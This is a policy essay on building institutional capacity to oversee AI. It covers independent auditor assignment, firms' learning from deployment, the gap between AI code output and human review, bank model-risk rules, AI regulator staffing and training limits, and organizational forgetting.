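The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers no longer choose their own auditors. A new federal body would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to audits, and the government would oversee the firms directly. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system and help new auditing firms enter the market. The proposal compares this system to crash tests and to financial audits of companies, where an independent board oversees the auditors.

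The best evidence for such a design comes from an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

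The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from assignment, payment or rechecking. Pollution is also easier to recheck than alignment. A competent second measurement of the same chimney should give about the same number, but competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model hid its abilities.

A developer that dislikes its assigned auditor, or has the most to hide, can stay out of an opt-in system. Congress could make participation compulsory, but it would still have to protect the clearinghouse from politicians. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, a nominally independent division, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Under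 similar pressure, a clearinghouse could replace developers' influence with the president's.

Accreditation could also lock in standards before anyone knows what a good AI audit looks like. A firm that had learned to pass today's accreditation would have little reason to invent better tests, and smaller evaluators might not be able to afford the paperwork. Rotating auditors among clients would discard what they had learned about each one, which the Italian results suggest is costly. It would also give more people access to clients' secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive.

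Assignments lasting several years would avoid some of this loss, provided the individuals rotated sooner. The clearinghouse could also start with rechecking alone, by giving a second team access to the redacted evidence and having it repeat a random sample of an embedded evaluator's tests. The first team would keep its knowledge of the company, and readers would have a second team's account of what the redacted evidence contained.

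## What firms learn from deploying AI

A firm that uses an AI system can watch it work on the firm's own cases, which developers and outside auditors rarely get to do. A hospital that uses a model to write discharge letters can compare each letter with the patient's record, which the developer has never seen, and can see whether night-shift doctors correct the model's mistakes. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) point out in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* that firms that build on a general-purpose model may, in turn, know little about how its developer designed it.

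Benchmarks could not supply some of this local knowledge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose developers took up AI coding tools. Adoption raised a developer's output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the estimated increase was only about 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months, so a short trial would have understated the later gain. The models also improved over those months, so practice may not explain all of the gain.

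### What a firm can miss

Rare failures may never show up in one firm's records. Suppose a hospital uses a model to write 5,000 discharge letters a year, and the model makes a dangerous error in one letter out of 10,000. Even if staff check every letter perfectly, the chance that they find no such error in a year is (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 61%. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, each version writes only 2,500 letters, and the hospital has about a 22% chance of seeing the error in any given version. A hundred such hospitals would together expect 50 errors a year, so they could learn a lot by pooling their reports.

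Other failures occur in cases whose outcomes the firm doesn't observe. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants its software rejected would have. The software could turn away good applicants for years while the bank's default rate stayed low.

Firms also depend on suppliers that can change a model after the firms have tested it. Deng and colleagues describe an interview study by Cobbe and others, who use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a firm can't see the decisions of companies further up its supply chain.

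Staff can also stop checking, especially when nearly everything they check is fine. The hospital's list of known errors would then get shorter, and its managers might conclude that the model had improved.

### Compliance on paper

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who do "responsible AI" work in industry, which includes testing systems for unfairness and explaining their decisions. The review, which covers research up to August 2025, found real progress. Before 2022, fairness testing was mostly improvised, and one study described developers discovering biases "by happenstance". Since 2023, many practitioners have reported established procedures, and some firms have made good documentation part of employees' performance reviews.

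The same obstacles keep coming up, however. More than 120 papers found that practitioners lacked expertise or training, and more than 120 reported that firms gave this work lower priority than building and launching AI. Over 100 described the available tools and guidelines as too abstract for the job. Start-ups had the most trouble getting support.

Tools for examining models are of limited use to people who lack the background to interpret the results, which is consistent with the research on prior knowledge. In one study, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing which were appropriate, then picked results that made the model look fair.

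Some firms also adopt procedures that change little. Studies of finance, healthcare and recruitment found organizations that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone qualified to do it. Practitioners elsewhere feared that their work was becoming box-ticking. Deng and colleagues call this *symbolic compliance*, an idea they take from legal research. Lauren Edelman showed that American employers responded to discrimination law by setting up formal procedures that could leave their practices largely unchanged, and Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy.

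The evidence for AI is suggestive, and Deng and colleagues say only that similar dynamics "may already be emerging". Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review is better evidence of what practitioners say about their firms than of whether the firms' systems became safer. Most of the studies also concern older predictive software, so the findings may not carry over to generative AI.

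### More code than people can review

Programming shows more directly what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it. Developers normally submit a change to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague can read, comment on and approve. The software that handles pull requests records each step.

A study by He and colleagues examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. To estimate how much of this rise was associated with AI use, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends. In their main estimate, AI use was associated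 with a smaller increase, of about 1.5 times, but they warn that its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

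These percentages can give the impression that people were doing less reviewing. If the starting shares apply to early 2025, the company's numbers look like this for every 100 pull requests it had then:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

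People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before but still fell behind. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Three a month may be close to the most one person can review thoroughly alongside other work.

None of this shows that the company's oversight was poor. A reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment, and an AI reviewer may catch errors that a tired colleague would miss. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain.

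Code review also teaches people how their colleagues' code works. By April 2026, almost a third of changes had gone through with no human reviewer, so fewer people would know the code when something broke, even if every change was sound.

Studies of public code give mixed evidence on how closely people review AI's work. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub got no review, and that other AI agents did much of the reviewing on the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organizations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific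 users produced most of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code, so people may well be checking AI's work more closely when they do review it.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed coding work further, to releases that users can install. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Together, three generations of tools increased commits, which are saved sets of code changes, by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

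Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines what AI has produced with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human work at the next stage. With equal weights on the two inputs, chosen here for illustration, one stage of such a model looks like this:

Y = (0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

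X is the AI-assisted work coming in, H is human effort and Y is the output, all starting at 1. If X rises to 10 and H stays the same, Y rises only to 1.26, and further increases in X would barely raise it. If H also doubles, Y reaches 2.51. A firm in this position would gain far more from adding reviewers than from producing more code.

But overwhelmed reviewers are only one possible explanation for the small rise in releases. Reviewers might instead have been rejecting bad code, or developers might have been writing programs they never meant to release. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months did not. The new apps may have been worse, or users may not have found them yet.

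### Bank rules for checking models

Banks had routines for checking models long before ChatGPT. American regulators issued guidance in 2011 on the statistical models that banks use for tasks such as estimating how likely a borrower is to default. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

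The central idea is *effective challenge*, which means that people who understand a model but are independent of its developers criticize it, and have enough standing to get it changed. These experts examine the model's design, usually before the bank uses it. The bank then compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and continues to monitor the model in case customers or markets change. It also keeps an inventory of its models and checks the ones it buys, even when the supplier won't reveal the code or data.

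The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that no fixed framework could have kept up with them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general expectations about risk management still apply, so banks are not free to ignore the risks.

The old routines would struggle with chatbots and general assistants. A bank can check a credit model's output against later repayments, but a chatbot's answer to a worried customer has no single correct value. Approving a model before first use gives less assurance if the supplier later changes it. The guidance also recommends extra analysis when a bank uses a model for a new purpose, which may be hard to keep up with if employees find new uses for a general assistant every day.

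On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners with the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the current administration's name for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners to consider what would happen if a system failed, rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC calls the framework a "living document" and expects to update it regularly.

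Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use their existing tools. This seems right for independent challenge, which doesn't depend on the technology. Comparing predictions with outcomes will need more adaptation, such as having staff grade a random sample of a chatbot's answers every week.

### How lessons reach regulators

Banks must report serious security breaches to their regulators within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). A chatbot that gives customers wrong mortgage advice may not have caused a breach, so the regulator might hear about it only from complaints. Deng and colleagues note that AI lacks the structured incident reviews common in other safety-critical industries.

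Examiners may do better because they visit many banks and can notice a recurring failure that looks like bad luck at any one of them. In June, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that examiners had started asking about AI in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that these agencies' umbrella group has published questions and document lists for examiners. Shared questions should make it easier to compare banks' answers, if someone collects them.

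Confidentiality can restrict what firms share about AI, whether they learned it from their own tests or from examiners. Some database companies have long used licences that forbid customers to publish performance tests without permission, and an AI supplier could impose similar terms. Banks also face limits on sharing what their examiners tell them. The Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group, asked the government to let banks pass supervisory information to suppliers where necessary, and for agencies to close gaps in their own staff's knowledge of AI (CBA, 2025). Without permission to share supervisory information, an examiner might find a fault that the bank cannot fully explain to the only company able to fix it.

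### Whether firms will learn unprompted

Firms have a reason to learn about failures that cost them money. A bank pays for much of the fraud it fails to detect, and a software company has to repair its own bugs. Lawsuits add to the pressure. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance leaves large gaps. The growth started from a low base, since few people used generative AI in 2021. Still, a firm without cover has good reason to look for problems early.

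This argument is much weaker when other people bear the losses. Suppose a bank could spend $300,000 a year checking whether its loan software rejects people unfairly. The checks would save the bank $100,000 in lost business and rejected applicants $1 million. That is far more than the checks cost, but the bank would lose $200,000 by paying for them. It would break even if it had to compensate applicants for a fifth of their losses. The bank may also prefer not to know, because an internal report showing discrimination could become evidence against it in court.

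Industry research fits this reply fairly well. Deng and colleagues found many accounts of managers resisting responsible AI work when it cost money or delayed a launch. In some firms, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers asked for it. Rejected loan applicants don't have that influence, because the software company's customer is the lender.

Even a firm with a strong commercial motive may learn only about what it measures. The company that He and colleagues studied put no limit on its spending on AI coding tools and chose merged pull requests as its measure. That measure showed the rise in output but not the shift from human to automated review.

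Regulation can change how firms behave before anyone enforces it. Deng and colleagues report that the prospect of scrutiny often led firms to hire staff and set up internal reviews. Bank examiners might therefore get some of the same effect by asking about AI at every visit, even though the April guidance is not enforceable. They would need to ask for evidence, such as the last three errors staff found and what the bank changed afterwards, because a bank can answer a question about its policy by sending the policy.

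## How far money and staff can speed up learning

Governments that want their AI regulator to learn faster usually start by giving it more money. The regulator can buy computing power within weeks and may fill new posts within months, but new staff need time to become good at the work. Building a capability in less time costs more or yields less, an effect management researchers call *time-compression diseconomies*.

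### Why doubling the budget does not halve the time

Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, compare a firm's know-how to the water in a bathtub. Research spending is the tap, which the firm can adjust at any moment, but the water level takes time to rise. They add that students may learn less on a one-year MBA than on a two-year one, even if the shorter course doubles every input except time.

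Suppose that an institution spends at a rate r for a time T, and that this adds K to its stock of knowledge:

K = T × r^0.7

The exponent is invented, but any value between 0 and 1 gives the same pattern. If the institution spends twice as fast for half as long, it pays the same in total and learns 19% less. To learn the same amount in half the time, it has to spend about 2.7 times as fast, which raises the total bill by 35%. Learning that amount in a quarter of the time raises the bill by 81%.

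One reason for the penalty is that some learning comes in cycles. In *Diseconomies of Time Compression*, Costa, Cool and Dierickx (2018) include cycle time and limits on how much an organization can absorb among the factors that determine the penalty's size. A regulator that accepts a safety case, for example, has to wait to find out whether it was right, and a bigger budget does not shorten the wait.

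The economist Edith Penrose described a related limit in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). New managers become fully useful only after they have worked with the people already at the firm. Those people also have to recruit and train the newcomers, which leaves less time for their own work. The number of experienced managers therefore limits how fast a firm can grow in any period. The limit loosens once the newcomers know enough to train others.

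Penrose wrote about managers, but her argument should also apply to people who test AI models. If each newcomer takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time for a year, a team that grows by 20% spends 5% of its experienced staff's time on training, and a team that doubles spends 25%.

It is less clear how often organizations run into these limits. Dierickx and Cool cite two studies from the 1960s in which rushed research yielded less, but they also say many kinds of asset do not behave this way. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, examined 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010 and found a penalty for going faster in only 12% of them. On average, a firm could have saved $6.3 million on a project by finishing a month sooner. Most of the firms were apparently building more slowly than the cheapest pace, so they could have sped up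 somewhat without raising their costs.

An oil company can speed up a project by hiring another contractor, so oil projects are a poor guide to learning. *Examining the Penrose Effect in an International Business Context* (Tan and Mahoney, 2005) is closer to Penrose's argument. In that study, Japanese firms that expanded quickly in American industries in one period tended to expand more slowly in the next. Neither this study nor the one on oil projects measured how much anyone learned, so the size of the penalty a regulator would face for expanding quickly is still a guess.

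### How long new technical staff take to settle in

The usual estimate is that new technical staff need about two years to join an organization's internal network of conversations. Lee and Allen (1981), in *Organizational Integration of New Technical Staff*, take this figure from Gerstberger's earlier findings. They also cite Pelz and Andrews, who found that people were most creative in their first three years at an organization but reached their peak overall usefulness only after at least four or five.

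Lee and Allen's 1982 study, *Integrating New Technical Staff*, shows where newcomers have trouble. On randomly chosen days over 15 weeks, they asked technical staff at an American chemical company's laboratory which colleagues they had talked to about technical matters. They then compared 68 people who had been there less than two years with 175 veterans. Newcomers talked to people in their own division about as much as veterans did. But newcomers who worked on product development had fewer than a third as many contacts with other divisions, and talked less to the marketing department.

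A new tester at an AI regulator might fit in well with the other testers and still not know which case officer needs her results. Hiring experienced people might not solve this. About 70% of the laboratory's newcomers had worked elsewhere first, and they were as well educated as the veterans.

The newcomers also published more than twice as many papers a year as the veterans, and some had many contacts outside the company. A regulator with many new staff may therefore be good at noticing new research but struggle to get anyone to use it.

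Lee and Allen studied one laboratory working with a fairly mature technology, and they counted conversations rather than measuring how well people did their jobs. Their two-year figure may be too high for a young AI office, where newcomers have no old network to break into, or too low, because few people there can show newcomers how things work.

### From 36 staff to 160

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Five days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. On 30 July, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gave slightly different figures from a Commission official: 38 people in the AI safety team, 34 in the regulation and compliance team, and 145 in the whole Office.

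Campaigners want many more staff. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, attributes a request for 160 staff by 2030 to an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts. Lawfare traces the number to a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models. The report is the firmer source, because neither Soares nor the research centre CERNAI mentions a staffing target when describing an open letter that urges the Commission to use its new powers.

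The two numbers count different things. The 36 people evaluate models, while the 160 would do all the work of supervising them, including legal work that the compliance team may already do. If that whole team belongs in the starting figure, the Office begins with 72 people rather than 36. This changes the required growth a great deal, even if nobody leaves:

| Expansion over four years | Growth a year | Staff in their first year | Staff in their first two years |
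|---|---|---|---|
| From 36 to 160 | 45% | 31% | 53% |
| From 72 to 160 | 22% | 18% | 33% |

In the faster expansion, almost a third of the staff would be new each year. From the second year on, more than half would have been there for less than two years, the period in Gerstberger's estimate.

If training each newcomer takes a quarter of a colleague's time for a year, growing the staff by 45% would use 11% of the experienced staff's time, which seems manageable. Hiring all 124 extra people at once would use the equivalent of the full-time work of 31 of the original 36 staff for a year. The burden would also fall unevenly, because most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe. Few of them might be able to train someone hired to work on biological risks.

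The Office as a whole has already grown almost this fast. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff around the end of 2024. An increase from 85 to 145 by July 2026 is roughly 40% a year. The Office can therefore probably recruit at the required speed, at least for a while, but headcounts do not show how well it has trained its new staff.

### What delays hiring and what delays learning

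The EU AI Office's staff has grown more slowly recently. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in September 2025 that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, for a total of about 160. Seven months after that deadline, it had 145.

One obstacle to hiring is that EU pay scales leave little room to match private offers. Recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with very low taxes, while technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. Recruits must also be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates have taken other jobs while waiting. Britain's AI Security Institute, which can pay more than normal civil-service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality, had about 250 staff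 by August 2025.

Public budgets add a delay before anyone can apply. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office by 38 people, but according to Soares those posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Suppose the money arrives in January 2027 and the Office fills the posts in six months. The new staff would start in July 2027 and, if Gerstberger's estimate holds, become fully part of the organization in July 2029. Halving the hiring time would bring that date forward by only three months.

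Hiring delays are still worth reducing. They are like the slack in the oil projects, because a candidate who waits six months for an answer learns nothing about the Office in the meantime. Removing that wait doesn't require rushing any training.

Higher pay could also shorten training if it attracted people who had already trained frontier models. The citizenship rule has the opposite effect. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small. An office that hires less experienced people because of the pay gap may meet its hiring target but then have to give them years of extra training.

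Security clearances can delay both hiring and learning. American top-secret clearances took around eight months on average in early 2025. Someone who starts work without one cannot see classified test results, so she may work for months before she can learn the most sensitive part of her job.

A vacant leadership post can slow the work of all the staff under it. The AI Office had no head of AI safety more than 100 days into its setup, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. The post was still empty in September 2025, but the Commission has since filled it, as MLex's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* reports. Before that appointment, the unit's new staff had no permanent head to decide how they should test models or who should sign off the results.

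### How fees sped up American drug reviews

American drug regulation is the best evidence that money can make a technical agency work faster. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In return, the agency agreed that by 1997 it would complete 90% of standard reviews within 12 months and 90% of priority reviews within six. About 1,300 people worked on drug reviews when the law passed, and the fees were meant to pay for about 600 more over five years.

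Drug reviews became much faster after industry fees paid for extra staff. Congress's auditors found in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and Fendrick found in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003) that the agency's staffing had more influence on review times than the source of its money.

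Researchers still disagree about how the fees affect drug safety. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, writes that dependence on fees has been associated with faster approvals and more withdrawals of unsafe drugs. Congress's auditors also found a higher rate of withdrawals after 1992, but the size of the increase depended on which years they compared. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt and colleagues, 2005) found no significant difference.

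The deadlines may have done more harm than the fees. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2012 study. Even so, the law may have saved lives overall by getting useful drugs to patients sooner. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most 56,000.

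The FDA's success is encouraging for an AI regulator but may be hard to copy. The agency had been judging whether drugs work since 1962, so it had three decades of experience to pass on to new reviewers. It also planned to grow by only about 8% a year. At that rate, about 7% of its review staff would be in their first year at any time, compared with 31% in the AI Office's faster expansion.

The FDA's work was also easier to divide than the AI Office's. Drug applications were already waiting for review, and a new reviewer could learn an established method and then shorten the queue. The AI Office has to work out what a good evaluation looks like while doing evaluations, and extra people help less with that. Money probably had a quick effect at the FDA because a trained organization was already there, but a single case isn't enough to prove this. A proper test would compare the FDA with a new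 agency that received similar funding for similar work.

Faster reviews also do not show that the FDA was learning faster, because an agency can decide sooner without understanding drugs any better. Until Congress changed the law in 2002, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring the safety of approved drugs, which is how it would learn whether its decisions had been right.

### What to ask for in a budget

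A regulator can expand its computing power almost as fast as it can pay for it. It can rerun an existing test on each new model for little more than the cost of the computing, and hire a contractor to build a new test in a few months. These are sensible uses for money that arrives suddenly. But contracts also take up the time of experienced staff, who have to tell the contractor what to test and decide whether the results are convincing.

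Judgement and shared routines grow more slowly, and a budget for them should cover several years. If the AI Office grew from 36 people to 160 by hiring 31 a year, training would take up 22% of experienced staff's time in the first year, which would be the hardest. Hiring 16 people in the first year, then 24, 34 and 50, would reach the same total and keep training close to 11% of their time each year. The slower start would leave the office with fewer people before 2030, and a government that expects a crisis before then might reasonably accept the heavier training load.

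The request should also include time for training. Assuming, as before, that each recruit takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time, training the first 16 will require the equivalent of four full-time experienced staff. Managers who leave this out will probably give those staff a full caseload as well, and the training will suffer. Hiring senior people first would help, since they can train the others.

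The FDA's experience suggests that the regulator should be careful about what it promises in return for funding. If it promises only faster decisions, staff may approve a doubtful model too easily as a deadline approaches. It could also promise to recheck a sample of past decisions each year and publish how many it would now change.

More staff will not remove every delay. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarizes New York Times reporting that limits on staff and money have hampered enforcement of the AI Act. But the newspaper also blames fears about European competitiveness and the Act's general exemption for tests before a model's release, which are not staffing problems.

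While it waits for new staff, the Office can narrow its work. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter that Soares describes, recommends concentrating on the few companies that develop the most capable models. The safety team has 38 people, or about one for each of the more than 30 companies that received the Office's first formal requests. If it concentrated on five companies, it would have seven or eight people for each.

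## How oversight capacity erodes

An institution can lose knowledge through forgetting or obsolescence even while it trains new staff, and the two need different remedies. *Forgetting* means that the institution no longer has the knowledge, for example because the only tester who understood a developer's monitoring system has resigned. *Obsolescence* means that the institution still has the knowledge, but it is less useful because AI systems have changed. For example, knowing every weakness of a 2024 chatbot may not help a tester much with an agent that works alone for a day.

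Higher pay might persuade the tester who knows the monitoring system to stay. It would keep the chatbot expert too, but her knowledge would still become outdated unless she had time to study newer models. Managers can easily confuse staff departures with outdated knowledge, because both lead to worse judgements.

*Organizational forgetting Part I* (2020), a literature review, distinguishes purposeful from accidental forgetting and finds the research scattered across unconnected fields. A testing body that deliberately drops an outdated benchmark, for example, frees its staff to learn something else.

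### What ships and aircraft show about forgetting

Most of the numerical evidence on forgetting comes from factories. The more units a factory has built, the less labour each new one usually takes. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time total past output doubled. If old output lowers costs less than recent output does, researchers infer that the factory has lost some of its experience. The usual equation is:

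E(t) = r × E(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

E is the factory's stock of experience in month t, q is the number of units it finished in the month before, and r is the share of old experience it keeps each month.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, fitted an equation of this kind to data from American yards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They estimated r at about 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped building for a year would keep only about 3% of its experience.

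Later work with better data found much less forgetting. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records from the National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building, and wrote that the rate of forgetting "may well be zero". *How economies forget*, a Financial Times essay by the economist César Hidalgo, gives Thompson's estimate as 3% to 6% a month, which compounds to 31% to 52% a year. Estimates of the yearly loss at these yards therefore range from zero to 97%.

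*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard 2000) examines Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984 and recorded the labour hours for each one. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours then rose again, which a simple learning curve cannot explain. Output had varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, and when Lockheed expanded after layoffs, it often could not rehire the same workers. Under the union's seniority rules, filling one vacancy could also move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn.

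Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience each month, or 61% over a year. He also measured something close to obsolescence in 1978, when Lockheed began building a version of its plane with a shorter fuselage and only about 70% of the production tasks carried over. When he left this change out of the calculation, he overestimated forgetting. An AI regulator that does not track which parts of its knowledge are out of date could similarly blame too many of its mistakes on resignations.

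Even this lower rate of forgetting may be too high. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked on aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's competitor. They compared costs before and after strikes, during which supervisors kept the line going without the production workers. Costs rose slightly after a strike and soon returned to normal. Parts shortages and strikes explained much of the later rise in costs that Benkard had attributed to forgetting, though the researchers had to estimate Lockheed's shortages indirectly.

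If Kleiner and colleagues are right, an organization can go without many of its workers for a while and lose little knowledge, as long as the people who know how the work fits together remain. A regulator could apply this by making sure at least two people know how to run each important test and whom to tell about the result.

These studies mostly measured hours of labour, which are very different from the quality of a judgement about AI. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* is somewhat closer. It covers 2,732 quality-improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and finds that forgetting affected quality gains too. Benkard suggests that Lockheed forgot quickly in part because its workers rarely repeated some tasks. A regulator that reviews two or three safety cases a year may have the same problem.

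### A simple model of erosion

When an institution loses knowledge, it also becomes worse at gaining more. A simple model shows how much this feedback could matter:

Next year's K = (1 − δ)K + b + aK

K is the institution's stock of useful knowledge, and δ is the share it loses each year to forgetting and obsolescence. Each year the institution also gains a fixed amount b, plus aK, the extra learning that its existing knowledge makes possible. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a regulator.

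As long as δ is greater than a, the stock settles at K = b/(δ − a), where gains equal losses. With b = 10, a = 0.15 and δ = 0.2, it settles at 200. If AI starts to change faster and δ rises to 0.5, the stock falls to about 29. An institution without the feedback (a = 0) but with a larger fixed inflow (b = 40) also starts at 200, but its stock falls only to 80 after the same rise in δ.

| Years after δ rises to 0.5 | K with feedback | K without feedback |
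|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 140 | 140 |
| 2 | 101 | 110 |
| 3 | 76 | 95 |
| 5 | 48 | 84 |
| Eventually | 29 | 80 |

After one year the two institutions look identical. A government that waited for evidence of a vicious circle would see little until the third year, when the institution with feedback would already have lost more than 60% of its useful knowledge.

Recovery is much slower than decline. With feedback, the stock falls halfway to its new level in under two years. If δ then returned to 0.2, the institution would need about 14 years to climb halfway back. Quadrupling the fixed inflow, b, to 40 would cut that to between two and three years, but time-compression diseconomies would probably make this cost more than four times as much. In this model the institution is never locked out of learning, because b continues even when the institution knows nothing.

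Two institutions with the same δ of 0.5 can need different remedies. Suppose one loses 44% of its knowledge each year when people leave, and a tenth of the rest becomes obsolete. The other loses a tenth through departures, and 44% of the rest becomes obsolete, so both keep half. If each halves its losses from departures, perhaps by paying people more, the first raises its eventual level from 29 to 67, but the second only to 31. The second would do better to spend the money on giving its staff time to study new models.

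Writing procedures into software preserves them when people leave, but it may not keep them current. Gerlach and Lange (2026) argue in *Fading Memories* that rule-based software stores an organization's knowledge stably, while machine-learning systems bring new risks because their predictions depend on historical data.

### Why some turnover can help

Newcomers can make an organization better informed even if they know less than the people they replace. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, reached this conclusion with a computer simulation. The simulation has 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. For each fact, each of 50 people either believes one of the two values or has no opinion. The organization also has official beliefs, which March calls its *code*. In every period, people adopt some of the code's beliefs, and the code moves towards the majority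 view among people whose beliefs match more of the facts than the code does.

The organization ended up knowing more when people adopted the code slowly, because they kept their unusual opinions for longer and some of those opinions were correct. When people adopted the code quickly, they soon all agreed with it, including its mistakes, and no differing opinions were left to correct it.

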